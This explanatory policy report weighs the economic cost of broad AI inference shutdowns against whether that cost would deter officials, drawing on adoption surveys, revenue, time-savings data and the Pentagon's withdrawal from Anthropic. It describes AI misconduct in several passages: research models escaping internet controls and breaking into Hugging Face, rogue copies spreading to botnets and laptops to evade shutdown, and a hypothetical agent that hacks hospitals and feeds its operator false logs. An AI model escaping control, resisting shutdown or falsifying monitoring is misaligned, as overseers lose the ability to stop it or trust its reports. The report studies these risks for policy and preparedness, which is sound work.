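# The economic cost of broad AI inference shutdowns and whether it would deter officials from ordering them

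## What a broad inference shutdown is and why its cost might delay it

A broad inference shutdown is an order that stops artificial intelligence services across many models, customers or facilities at once, including uses that nobody suspects of causing harm. Governments might consider one if an AI system appeared to be acting outside its operators' control. Businesses and public services run on many of the same machines, so the order would do immediate damage of its own. The prospect of that damage might make officials slow to give the order, or unwilling to give it at all, but that is a separate question from how large the damage would be.

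Both became practical questions in the summer of 2026. In July, during cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, research models bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models. The models were running with reduced safeguards. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* reports that, according to OpenAI, its products and customer data were unaffected. Two days after the incident was disclosed, two members of the US Congress introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep a working means of halting them, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. The Indian Express (2026) reported in September that the bill had stalled, and that California's governor, who had vetoed a similar requirement nearly two years earlier, had asked a panel of experts to consider one.

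### Training, inference and the machines behind them

Training is the computation that produces a model. It runs an enormous amount of text and other data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request or carry out a task. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model.

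Many AI systems now act as agents, which use software tools to do things like send an email, change a customer's record or approve a payment. Each step requires more inference, so cutting off inference stops the agent from taking the next step but doesn't undo the steps it has already taken. Gulf News points out that if an agent has already sent a payment instruction to another system, the instruction may remain in effect after the agent stops, and someone has to find out whether the money has gone.

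Training the largest models takes thousands of chips for weeks or months. Running one takes only enough chips to hold the weights and compute the reply. A popular service runs many copies at once, but each copy needs far fewer chips than the cluster that trained it, and it could run somewhere else. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, argues that, as a result, the sites that could run a model are more numerous, smaller and less visible than the sites that could have produced it. Once a dangerous model exists, restrictions on training come too late for that model. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that favors the ability to halt AI development, concludes that governments would then have to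 concentrate on inference.

Those smaller sites often do other work. A general-purpose data center that runs AI models may also process payments, store medical records and serve websites. An order that closes the building or cuts its power would stop all of it. Even an order limited to AI would stop the AI that a bank or hospital has built into its own software.

### Known machines and unknown machines

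There is little need for a broad shutdown if a suspect model runs only on its developer's machines and the developer knows which ones. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause a civilizational catastrophe, accepts the off switch as a practical and effective safeguard in this situation, because the operator can disconnect the model, revoke its permissions or shut down the hardware. The model's customers lose service, which may hurt them, but rival models and unrelated computing keep running.

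Shutting down the model is harder when copies may be running on machines that nobody has identified. Authorities could try to trace them, for instance through their internet addresses. In Barnett and colleagues' optimistic scenario, the system has reached only a few data centers, which are easy to find and fairly simple to switch off. In their pessimistic scenario, many copies run on personal computers or on a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, and finding them could be effectively impossible. If officials cannot tell which machines run the suspect model, they can still attempt a broad shutdown, which means trying to stop every machine that might be running it.

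In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) builds his plan for such emergencies around that possibility. He does not assume that authorities can identify the system or the machines it depends on, and he thinks indiscriminate disruption may be necessary, and even likely. His plan has three classes of response. The mildest disrupts at most a single data center. The next shuts down groups of machines, whole cloud regions or parts of the network, and the last shuts down critical infrastructure such as electric power. He expects few incidents to extend only slightly beyond one data center, because a system that has spread that far has probably spread to many places. The cost of the response would then jump rather than rise gradually.

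Colgan and colleagues describe six escalating options: monitoring, voluntarily cutting the system's network access and credentials, shutting down the model, shutting down the facility, forced disconnection from the network, and forced disconnection from the electrical grid. They rank the last as the least precise and the most expensive.

In TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, an executive at ThoughtSpot, which sells data analytics software to companies, writes that a large organization runs thousands of connected models and agents, and that shutting them all down to stop one misbehaving agent would do more damage than the agent. That is surely right for one misbehaving agent, but it doesn't settle the case that worries the researchers, in which the incident might do far more damage.

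Shutting down data centers would not stop a copy of an AI system running on somebody's laptop. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that AI runs on phones and laptops as well as in data centers, and that one would have to find all of it before shutting it down. For a system that has spread that widely, Barnett and colleagues can suggest only desperate measures for further research, including shutting down parts of the grid and using electromagnetic weapons to disable electronics over a wide area, and they are unsure that any would work. A broad shutdown may therefore fail in the situation that leads people to propose it. Officials would have to weigh a nearly certain cost against a doubtful benefit, because the emergency may not be real and the shutdown may not reach the whole system.

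### The argument in five premises

The claim that cost would deter officials is easier to assess when broken into its parts:

1. A broad shutdown would stop a great deal of economic and public activity.
2. That cost is certain and immediate, while the harm averted is uncertain.
3. The officials who give the order take the blame for the cost.
4. They therefore wait, or refuse.
5. Against a system that spreads quickly, waiting forfeits much of the benefit.

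In this report, deterrence means discouraging officials from ordering a shutdown. Gruetzemacher also writes about deterring the AI, since a system that might seize control would face more risk in trying if it expected a forceful human response. The two are connected because a threat of shutdown does little to deter an AI if officials would not carry it out. But voters can deter their government from ordering a shutdown whatever the AI expects.

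**How much would stop.** Counts of users and spending are only indirect evidence about the first premise. The important measure is dependence, meaning the loss people suffer when a service stops, after they have switched to whatever substitutes they can find in the time available. A firm may use AI all day and lose little if an older model, another supplier or a manual procedure can keep the work going. Observed outages are better evidence than usage because they show what people did when the service failed, but opinions are easier to find. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that workflows could be disrupted overnight if a model suddenly became unavailable. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security expects smaller companies to suffer more, since they are more likely to rely on the same few models. Both predictions are plausible, but neither includes an estimate of the losses.

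The cost of a shutdown is certain, but the harm it would prevent is not. Judging whether this would delay an order requires evidence on how often alarms turn out to be false, how fast investigators can tell, and how bad a real emergency would be. Uncertainty alone is no reason to wait. People pay insurance premiums against fires that may never happen, and an official who compared only expected losses would order a shutdown whenever the expected harm exceeded the expected cost of the shutdown. Gruetzemacher proposes roughly this rule, with the threshold for each class of response set near the damage the response would do. No such threshold is in general use. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the policy research organization RAND, found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger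 an emergency response.

The argument that cost would delay a shutdown depends most on the premise that officials would be blamed more for a false alarm than for a missed emergency. If so, a shutdown could be good for the public but bad for the official who orders it. When a shutdown prevents a catastrophe, people see the canceled operations and missed payrolls but not the catastrophe. To support the premise, one would have to compare the inquiries, dismissals and lost elections that followed other costly stoppages with what happened to officials who wrongly held back. The premise is not obviously true for AI in 2026. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a poll in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity. An official facing such voters might expect more blame for waiting than for a false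 alarm.

**Waiting or refusing.** Actual decisions are the best evidence of whether officials would delay or refuse a shutdown, but there are very few for AI. One is the US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026. Officials' behavior in other costly emergencies can also help, as can exercises such as RAND's *Infinite Potential*, in which participants played the president's senior security advisers during a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to authorize a shutdown if they know its harm will be manageable, and he recommends securing food, medical supplies and power partly for that reason. This is plausible, but he doesn't test it. He notes that some shutdowns could be automatic, like the circuit breakers that halt stock trading when prices plunge, and so wouldn't depend on officials' willingness to act during a crisis. But he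 considers automatic shutdowns poorly suited to the most destructive measures, where a false alarm would be ruinous, so people would still have to decide whether to order the most costly ones.

How much officials lose by waiting depends on how fast the system spreads and how fast they can order a shutdown. Gruetzemacher describes a short window in which a capable system has escaped control but still depends on machines that people can identify. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. Measurements of how fast AI systems can copy themselves and how long the copies go unnoticed, along with realistic timings for an order, would help show how much delay matters. If a system can set itself up elsewhere before anyone can detect it and issue an order, Colgan and colleagues think a shutdown is unlikely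 to work. In that case, officials lose little by hesitating. Delay matters most when a system spreads slowly enough for a prompt order to stop it but too fast for a late one.

### Three causes of a late order

A late or missing shutdown order does not by itself show that cost deterred officials. To an outside observer, it would look the same if they lacked the legal power to act or did not know where the system was. Colgan and colleagues consider the gap in legal power serious in the United States.

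In a hypothetical case from the Brown paper, a mid-sized firm licenses a model from its developer, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it as an agent on rented machines in a shared data center. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems, and creates new credentials for itself. It feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The developer has no control over the adapted agent or the hardware. An official willing to shut this system down could still take weeks to do it, first because nobody knows there is anything to stop and then because the people who would normally stop it cannot.

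Each of these obstacles needs a different remedy. Making a shutdown narrower or less costly helps when an official is unwilling to order one, but not when the official lacks the authority. A new statute would grant that authority but wouldn't help locate the machines. Better tracking of AI chips would help locate them, and it could also make officials more willing to act, because an official who can identify the ten machines at fault doesn't need to shut down a whole region. Failure to find the system can therefore make an official unwilling, because the only order available is then a more costly one.

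Doubt about whether an emergency exists can also delay a shutdown. Colgan and colleagues write that earlier responses may fail because, among other reasons, people cannot agree quickly enough that a system is out of control. An official who asks for more proof may fear the cost or may not know whether there is an emergency. Researchers cannot tell which from records that show only the date of a decision.

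### Unwillingness through dependence

The most detailed account of the unwilling official, or of someone in a similar position, comes from safety engineering. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI a method that engineers developed for industries where accidents kill people. In STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a controller watches a process through sensors and acts to keep it within safe limits, and accidents happen when that loop fails. STPA, the accompanying analysis, is used to identify how each action could be unsafe. The controller might fail to act when necessary, as when a needed shutdown is never ordered; act unnecessarily, as when a shutdown follows a false alarm; act at the wrong time; or act for too long or too short a period.

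Barrett and colleagues list a "lack of willingness" arising from dependency as one reason a controller might fail to act. The people in charge see that they ought to take a system offline or restrict it, but they do not. Barrett and colleagues divide this dependency into four kinds. Dependency is economic when an organization relies on the system for revenue or competitive advantage, and operational when taking the system offline would disrupt critical infrastructure or services. It is political when powerful interests have invested in AI and resist limits on their returns. It is psychological when decision-makers have committed money and reputation to an AI project and so find it hard to admit a problem that would require shutting it down.

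Barrett and colleagues analyze possible causes, but they did not observe officials or count refusals. They call their table of causes preliminary and do not claim it is exhaustive. Their example of a controller is an employee of a company that provides an AI service, who works more directly with the AI system than a minister would. The study largely leaves out the regulatory layers above that employee. Extending the account to government is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one, since the pressures are recognizable at any level.

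Even so, the division is useful for testing the five premises, which mainly concern the economic and operational kinds. Backup suppliers and manual procedures would reduce these two kinds, and if Gruetzemacher is right, officials would then act sooner. The same measures might not reduce the political and psychological kinds. A minister whose career depended on a national AI program could hesitate to shut it down even if every hospital had a working substitute.

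## Surveys, revenue and time savings: how much private activity uses AI inference

Nobody has directly measured how much private business depends on AI. Economists instead ask firms whether they use it, add up what customers pay for it, multiply the hours it saves by workers' pay, or ask people how much money they would want to go without it. The last three methods put the value of a day's use between $0.3 billion and $1 billion. These figures describe ordinary days with the service running, so they are only a starting point for estimating the cost of a shutdown.

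### Counting users

About one US firm in five uses AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of firms used it between December 2025 and early May 2026, based on a nationally representative survey that the Bureau conducts every two weeks. A government working paper summarized by TechInformed puts the share just above 21% for the second quarter of 2026. Comparisons with earlier years need care because the Bureau changed its question in November 2025, as the Federal Reserve (2026) notes. The Bureau previously asked about AI used in "producing goods or services" and now asks about "any of its business functions," so a firm that uses a chatbot only for marketing now counts as a user.

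*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year. That figure counts all firms equally, and weighting them by number of employees raises it to 32%. Surveys of workers produce even higher figures. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) compares the 18% of firms with the roughly 41% of individuals who reported using generative AI for work in November 2025. Some of these individuals presumably use it without the knowledge of the person who answers the Census survey for their firm.

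The consulting firm McKinsey reports by far the highest share. Almost nine in ten respondents to its 2026 survey said their organizations regularly use AI in at least one business function, according to ICT Business' *AI Adoption Outruns Financial Returns*. The sample probably explains much of the difference. McKinsey collected 1,719 online responses from 97 countries in May and June, and IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* notes that 36% of respondents worked for organizations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Much of the use is also shallow. Even in IT, the function where scaling up agents was most common, only 12% of respondents said their organizations were doing so. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), eight in ten respondents say AI has made them more productive, yet the share who say it contributes anything to their organization's operating profit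 has hardly changed in a year.

Adoption surveys are therefore a poor measure of dependence, since they count a firm as a user whether losing AI would briefly inconvenience it or shut down its whole order-processing system. Both surveys also cover AI in general, including software such as a fraud filter on a bank's own servers, which could keep running under an order against cloud-hosted models.

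### What customers pay

Businesses that build on a developer's models usually pay by the amount they use, so the developer's revenue reflects how heavily customers use AI as well as how many customers there are. The best figures come from Anthropic, which had to disclose its finances ahead of a share listing planned for November 2026. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO* (2026) cites reports that the company's run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was more than $65 billion at the end of July. It was about $71 billion on September 30 and $81 billion a month later, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*.

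OpenAI's figures still rest on unnamed sources. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* that the company's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. That looks high beside a later report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which gives revenue of $10 billion for the whole third quarter, a rate of $40 billion a year. Both figures can be right only if sales climbed very steeply late in the quarter or if they count different things. The Straits Times adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have historically calculated their revenue differently, so adding the two companies' figures gives only a rough total.

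Spending on AI gives a minimum estimate of the benefit buyers expect from it. A company that spends $1,000 a month on a model presumably expects at least $1,000 of benefit, or it would cancel. Most buyers expect more than they pay, and the developer's revenue doesn't include that excess or the value to people who use the model free. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users, which implies that more than a billion people use it free.

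The floor is less certain than it sounds because it reflects what customers expect to gain from AI. Companies still testing whether AI pays for itself may be spending more than they get back, and McKinsey's flat profit figures suggest that some are. A little of the revenue also comes from uses that officials might not mind stopping. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, and Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) says these probably include rival laboratories that train their own models on the answers Anthropic's models give.

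Revenue figures go out of date quickly. According to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026), Anthropic took in $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and about $11.6 billion in the second. The third-quarter figure was about $17 billion. Average daily revenue therefore rose from $53 million to $127 million and then to $185 million. An official using a six-month-old estimate would have less than a third of the current figure.

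### Hours saved, multiplied by pay

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run a quarterly survey of US adults aged 18 to 64. They ask people who used generative AI for their job in the past week how many more hours the same work would have taken without it. They count all other workers as saving no time. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026), they estimate that the time saved equaled 2.17% of all hours worked in the second quarter of 2026, up from 1.41% in late 2024.

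The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week. Assuming these users work average hours, they saved about 5.5% of their work time, or a little over two hours in a 40-hour week. *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reported almost the same saving per user, 5.4%, in February 2025, so the total time saved seems to have grown mainly because more people use the tools.

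This method comes closest of the four to measuring what a working week would be like without AI. But people are bad at judging how long a task would have taken without it, and someone who saves an hour may spend it on extra work or on nothing much. The highest answer available is "more than 4" hours, so a programmer who hands 20 hours of work to agents gives the same answer as a colleague who saved five. Work done by an agent that answers customers with no employee involved may not be counted. These last two problems may explain why the share of hours saved stayed at about 2.2% between the first and second quarters of 2026, when Anthropic's revenue more than doubled.

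### What people would accept to go without

Consumer surplus is the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an initial estimate by Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson that generative AI produced $97 billion of consumer surplus in the United States in 2024, compared with about $7 billion in revenue.

In the fuller version of this work, *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would give up all AI tools for one month, starting the next morning, for a sum of money. They offered each person one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, chosen at random. The share of people who refuse at each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under it is the average value of a month's access. In March 2026 that average was $124.50, which comes to $172 billion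 a year for 115 million users. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* has since raised the total to $183 billion for July 2026. The total rose because the number of users grew, even though the average value per person fell slightly after March.

The median was only about $11, meaning half of users would give up AI for a month for that much or less. The total depends heavily on a minority who would want far more. Twelve percent turned down $500, but the calculation assumes they would accept that amount. If they would hold out for $2,000, the average would rise by about $180, more than doubling. However, the answers are hypothetical, and people may ask for more in a survey than they would accept in practice.

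The question fits a broad shutdown well because in both cases people lose every AI tool at once and at short notice. Users should lose less from an order against a single developer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that people who use several tools do not value access significantly more than people who use one, which they say may hint that the tools are good substitutes.

### The value of one day

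OpenAI's reported run rate of $70 billion a year is $0.19 billion a day, and Anthropic's $81 billion is $0.22 billion, for a total of $0.41 billion. With Anthropic's July figure of $65 billion, the total would be $0.37 billion. A more cautious estimate, based on quarterly revenue, is $0.29 billion a day, since the two companies together took in about $27 billion over the 92 days of the third quarter. Even the highest of these figures is about an eighth of 1% of daily world output.

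US employers paid compensation, including benefits, at an annual rate of $16,350 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *National Income* (2026). Applying the time-savings figure of 2.17% gives $354 billion a year, or $0.97 billion a day. Using only wages and salaries, which the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Compensation of Employees* (2026) puts at $13,453 billion, lowers the daily figure to $0.80 billion. These daily figures are averages over all 365 days. Most people work about 250 days a year, so the higher figure becomes $1.4 billion for a typical workday and much less for a Sunday.

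This calculation assumes that AI users earn average pay. They probably earn more, because AI use is concentrated in knowledge-intensive industries, so the result may be too low. The calculation also includes government employees' pay, so it does not measure private activity alone.

| Method | Value per calendar day | Whose activity | Which AI it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption surveys | None | US firms (Census); mostly larger organizations worldwide (McKinsey) | All AI, including software on a firm's own servers |
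| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $0.29–0.41 billion | Customers worldwide | Almost entirely cloud-hosted inference, from two developers only |
| Hours saved, multiplied by pay | $0.80–0.97 billion | US workers | Generative AI wherever it runs |
| Consumer surplus | $0.50 billion | US adults aged 18 to 64 | Mainly cloud-hosted chatbots; people may overlook AI built into search and other services |

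None of these methods isolates cloud-hosted inference exactly, though revenue comes closest. The hours saved are worth roughly two to three times as much as the revenue, even though the revenue is worldwide and the hours are only American. Part of the gap is value that users keep, since an employer whose staff each save two hours a week typically pays far less than two hours' wages for the tool, and many staff use a free one. Another part arises because the revenue figure omits sales by Google, Microsoft and other suppliers. The gap may also be overstated, because the calculation values every saved hour at full pay even if the worker did nothing useful with it.

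Adding the rows together would count some of the hours saved twice. Nearly half of the people in the March consumer survey use AI for work, so the sums they asked for already include some of the value of those hours.

Developers would also lose money. NDTV Profit reports that $70.7 billion of Anthropic's spending commitments fall due in the 12 months after September 30, which is about $0.19 billion a day. An order to stop inference would cut off the company's income at once, but it would still owe its computing bills unless its contracts excused it.

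### Why the first days might cost more or less than average

The first days of a shutdown could each cost more than a year's value divided by 365, a figure that assumes every day without AI costs the same. A firm that has moved its customer service to an AI agent may no longer have staff to answer the phones, and it cannot hire and train replacements overnight. Bick and colleagues' question assumes that the same worker could do the same task more slowly without AI. Where that is no longer true, the firm loses the whole task and any work that depends on it. These losses should shrink as people find another supplier or relearn the manual procedure.

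The first days could also cost less, because a lot of work can wait. Someone who delays a report from Monday to Thursday loses very little if she catches up by the end of the month. After a few weeks, though, the backlog may be too large to clear in normal hours, and some customers will have gone elsewhere.

For a shutdown of a few days, the estimated loss depends more on whether work can wait than on which method one chooses. Suppose a shutdown lasts two working days at $1.4 billion a day, for a simple estimate of $2.8 billion. If people later make up 70% of the work at no extra cost, the loss falls to about $0.85 billion. If stalled processes instead triple the damage, it rises to $8.5 billion. Both assumptions are hypothetical, but the second result is ten times the first, while the highest daily figure in the table is little more than three times the lowest.

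### Software development as a test

Programmers have arranged their jobs around AI more than most workers have, and their tools keep dated records of what they produce. The AI tools in the two studies below mostly depend on cloud-hosted models. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, runs on the programmer's laptop, but its model runs in a data center, so a shutdown of cloud inference would disable it.

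*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer decided in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it takes effect. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared the change in each developer's monthly output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same.

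Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times the earlier level. After allowing for changes that affected the whole company in a given month, He and colleagues attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI. Two other statistical methods gave smaller effects of about 14% and 18%, neither of which was significant at the 5% level. The company did not limit the use of AI tools, so He and colleagues regard its results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

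By the end of the study, the company credited AI with about 90% of its pull requests. If a shutdown returned developers to their old pace, output would fall by much less than that, about 32% based on the 1.46 estimate or 52% based on the raw doubling. The loss would be smaller for older code, because adoption raised output by 44% in projects begun since 2022 but by only about 12% in earlier ones, an effect too small to distinguish from zero.

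Going back to working without AI might be harder than that arithmetic suggests, because the company had also changed how it checks code. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. A shutdown would therefore remove the company's main tool for reviewing code as well as for writing it, although there would be less new code to review.

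Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of about 1.7. If other customers are similar, AI developers' revenue has grown much faster than the output those customers would lose in a shutdown.

Pull requests are still an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked work through to finished software, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier, before the tools had spread so widely. Using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, raised the number of commits (small saved changes to code) by 180%,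 the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and the number of releases (finished versions) by only 30%.

If losing the tools reversed those gains, developers would make about 64% fewer commits but only 23% fewer releases. The public might notice even less, because Demirer and colleagues found more new apps on four large app marketplaces but no increase in how much people used them. But their data leave out the software that large organizations write for themselves, which is where a bank might feel the loss first.

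Neither study observed what happens when developers lose the tools, and losing them may not be the reverse of gaining them. Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which code and later human effort, such as reviewing, are strong complements, meaning that more of one does little good without more of the other. Their estimate of the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. A simplified version with equal weights is

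Y = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where Y is finished output, C is code and H is human effort, all starting at 1. The exponent of −3 comes from the elasticity: (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. If AI doubles the amount of code, output rises by only 21%. If the amount of code falls to half its original level, output drops by 39%.

Suppose a firm adopts AI, doubles its code and keeps all its programmers. In a shutdown, its output falls from 1.21 to 1, a loss of 17%. A second firm also doubles its code but lays off half the people who could write it by hand. Its output falls from 1.21 to 0.61, a loss of 50%. Just before the shutdown, the two firms would have looked the same in every adoption survey and spent the same amount on AI.

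## Public records: how far government, health care and finance rely on AI and shared data centers

A shutdown can harm people in ways that AI developers' revenue doesn't reflect, such as by delaying a diagnosis or a benefit payment. Official records show where public services and banks use AI, but contain far less information about which of those services would fail without it.

### The US federal inventory

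US law requires most federal agencies to list their uses of AI every year. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a White House office that supervises the agencies, combines the lists. The 2025 edition contains 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that 445 of these uses, or 12.3%, count as high-impact, meaning the AI's output is the principal basis for an outcome, such as a decision about someone's benefits.

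Well under half of the listed uses are in regular operation. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which rebuilds the list from OMB's file, shows 1,040 deployed tools, 440 pilots, 1,479 uses still in development or acquisition, 314 retired uses and 338 with no stage given. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counts 1,818 uses as "deployed or piloted." That figure seems to include the 338 uses with no stage given, because it equals the total minus the uses that are retired or still in development or acquisition. Depending on how many of those 338 are deployed, the number of deployed tools is between 1,040 and 1,378, or 29% to 38% of the list.

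Some of the listed uses are in services where an interruption could hurt people. Brookings found that 166 of the Department of Veterans Affairs' uses, 45% of its total, support health and medical services, as do 89 at the Department of Health and Human Services. At the Social Security Administration, 17 uses support service delivery and benefits processing. Because these counts include pilots and planned tools, they are better evidence of where agencies want to use AI than of where they depend on it.

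A single entry can also represent either one small tool or software used throughout an agency. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) lets agencies report 20 common uses collectively, including drafting documents, writing code, sorting help-desk requests and managing cybersecurity controls. An agency where 50,000 people draft letters with AI could report that use once. The form does not collect the number of people who use a tool.

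The high-impact label also does not identify which services would fail in a shutdown. It is based on how much an AI's output determines an outcome, not on what would happen if the output stopped. Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had flagged as affecting rights or safety in 2024 but no longer classed as high-impact in 2025. For more than half, agencies said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. The 32 include software that helps triage threats at FBI field offices. If such software stopped, an office that receives more tips than its staff can read might miss an urgent one. Conversely, an agency that lost a high-impact tool could have its staff decide the same cases by hand.

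### British public services and financial firms

In March 2024, the National Audit Office, which audits UK government spending, reported that 37% of the 87 public bodies it surveyed had deployed AI, usually for one or two purposes, while 70% were piloting or planning uses. In the National Health Service, stroke units use AI software to help interpret brain scans, and some clinicians use AI to write up their consultations. Doctors can read the scans without the software, but stroke patients can lose brain function within minutes, so how much a shutdown would harm them depends on whether a suitable doctor is available at the time.

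In November 2024, the UK's financial supervisors, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, published a survey in which 75% of financial firms said they already used AI. The firms rated only 16% of their uses as highly material to the business, and 2% of uses involved fully autonomous decisions. These answers suggest that most banks could have kept operating without AI at that time, though the survey predates the spread of AI agents.

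The same survey found more reliance on shared suppliers. The three most commonly named cloud companies made up 73% of the cloud providers that firms reported, and the top three model suppliers made up 44% of the model providers. That month, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial supervisors internationally, warned about dependence on a small number of suppliers. An order closing a large cloud company's facilities could therefore disrupt many banks at once, including those that use little AI.

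### The Pentagon's withdrawal from Anthropic

The US Defense Department doesn't report to OMB's inventory, but its break with Anthropic in 2026 shows how long a large organization can take to replace one AI supplier. Until early that year, Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model authorized in classified settings, according to Fortune (2026). The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. During the negotiations, an official conceded that the military would have difficulty replacing Claude quickly, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

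On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. In the same post, he gave the Defense Department and similar agencies six months to stop, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

A March 6 memo from the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, covered systems for nuclear weapons, ballistic missile defense and cyber warfare, and gave contractors 180 days to stop using Anthropic's products on defense work, CBS News reported. Exemptions were limited to "mission-critical activities" with "no viable alternative," and a unit that wanted one had to submit a plan for reducing the risk, according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). Only Davies could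 approve exemptions.

The deadline then slipped from August 27, six months after the original order, to September 2 under the March memo, and to September 29 under a nearly identical memo dated April 2 (Breaking Defense, 2026). On September 10, Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said that about 90% of the work had moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On October 5, 220 days after the president's order, the department told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

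Part of the difficulty was that the department had built other software around Claude. Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that organizes intelligence and helps identify targets, relied on prompts and workflows built with Claude, according to Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026). Michael said in September that Maven had moved to other models months earlier. The BBC's sources said the department was still using Claude in late September, including for operations against Iran, and called it critical for sorting large amounts of information. Lauren Kahn, a former defense official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed such tools "are not just plug and play."

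Lockheed Martin, a large defense contractor, expected much less trouble. KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reported that the company predicted "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on a single supplier of language models. Michael himself later said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on one model.

The department kept Claude running while it prepared replacements, so the 220 days don't show which operations would have failed in a sudden stop on February 28 or how much harm that would have done. Technical difficulty may not explain the whole delay. In early March, Anthropic and the department were still discussing whether the department could keep using Claude, and the BBC could not establish why the August deadline had passed. The safest conclusion is that officials judged an immediate stop too disruptive in wartime, even with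 other companies' models available to replace Claude.

The case is weaker evidence about officials who fear an AI system, because these officials may not have been very afraid. Davies' memo did warn of "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter" and still allowed 180 days, which looks like dependence overriding fear. But in August, a federal court in California struck down a related government action as unlawful retaliation against Anthropic, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reported that a month later, a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply chain risk.

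### What else runs in the same buildings

An order limited to AI would affect the tools described so far. Closing a general-purpose data center would also stop any systems for patient records, payments and emergency communications that run on ordinary servers there, because those servers share electricity, cooling and network connections with the AI chips. A service hosted elsewhere may also stop if it needs to check passwords or fetch data from a machine in the closed building. A fire at a South Korean government data center in 2025 took public services offline in this way.

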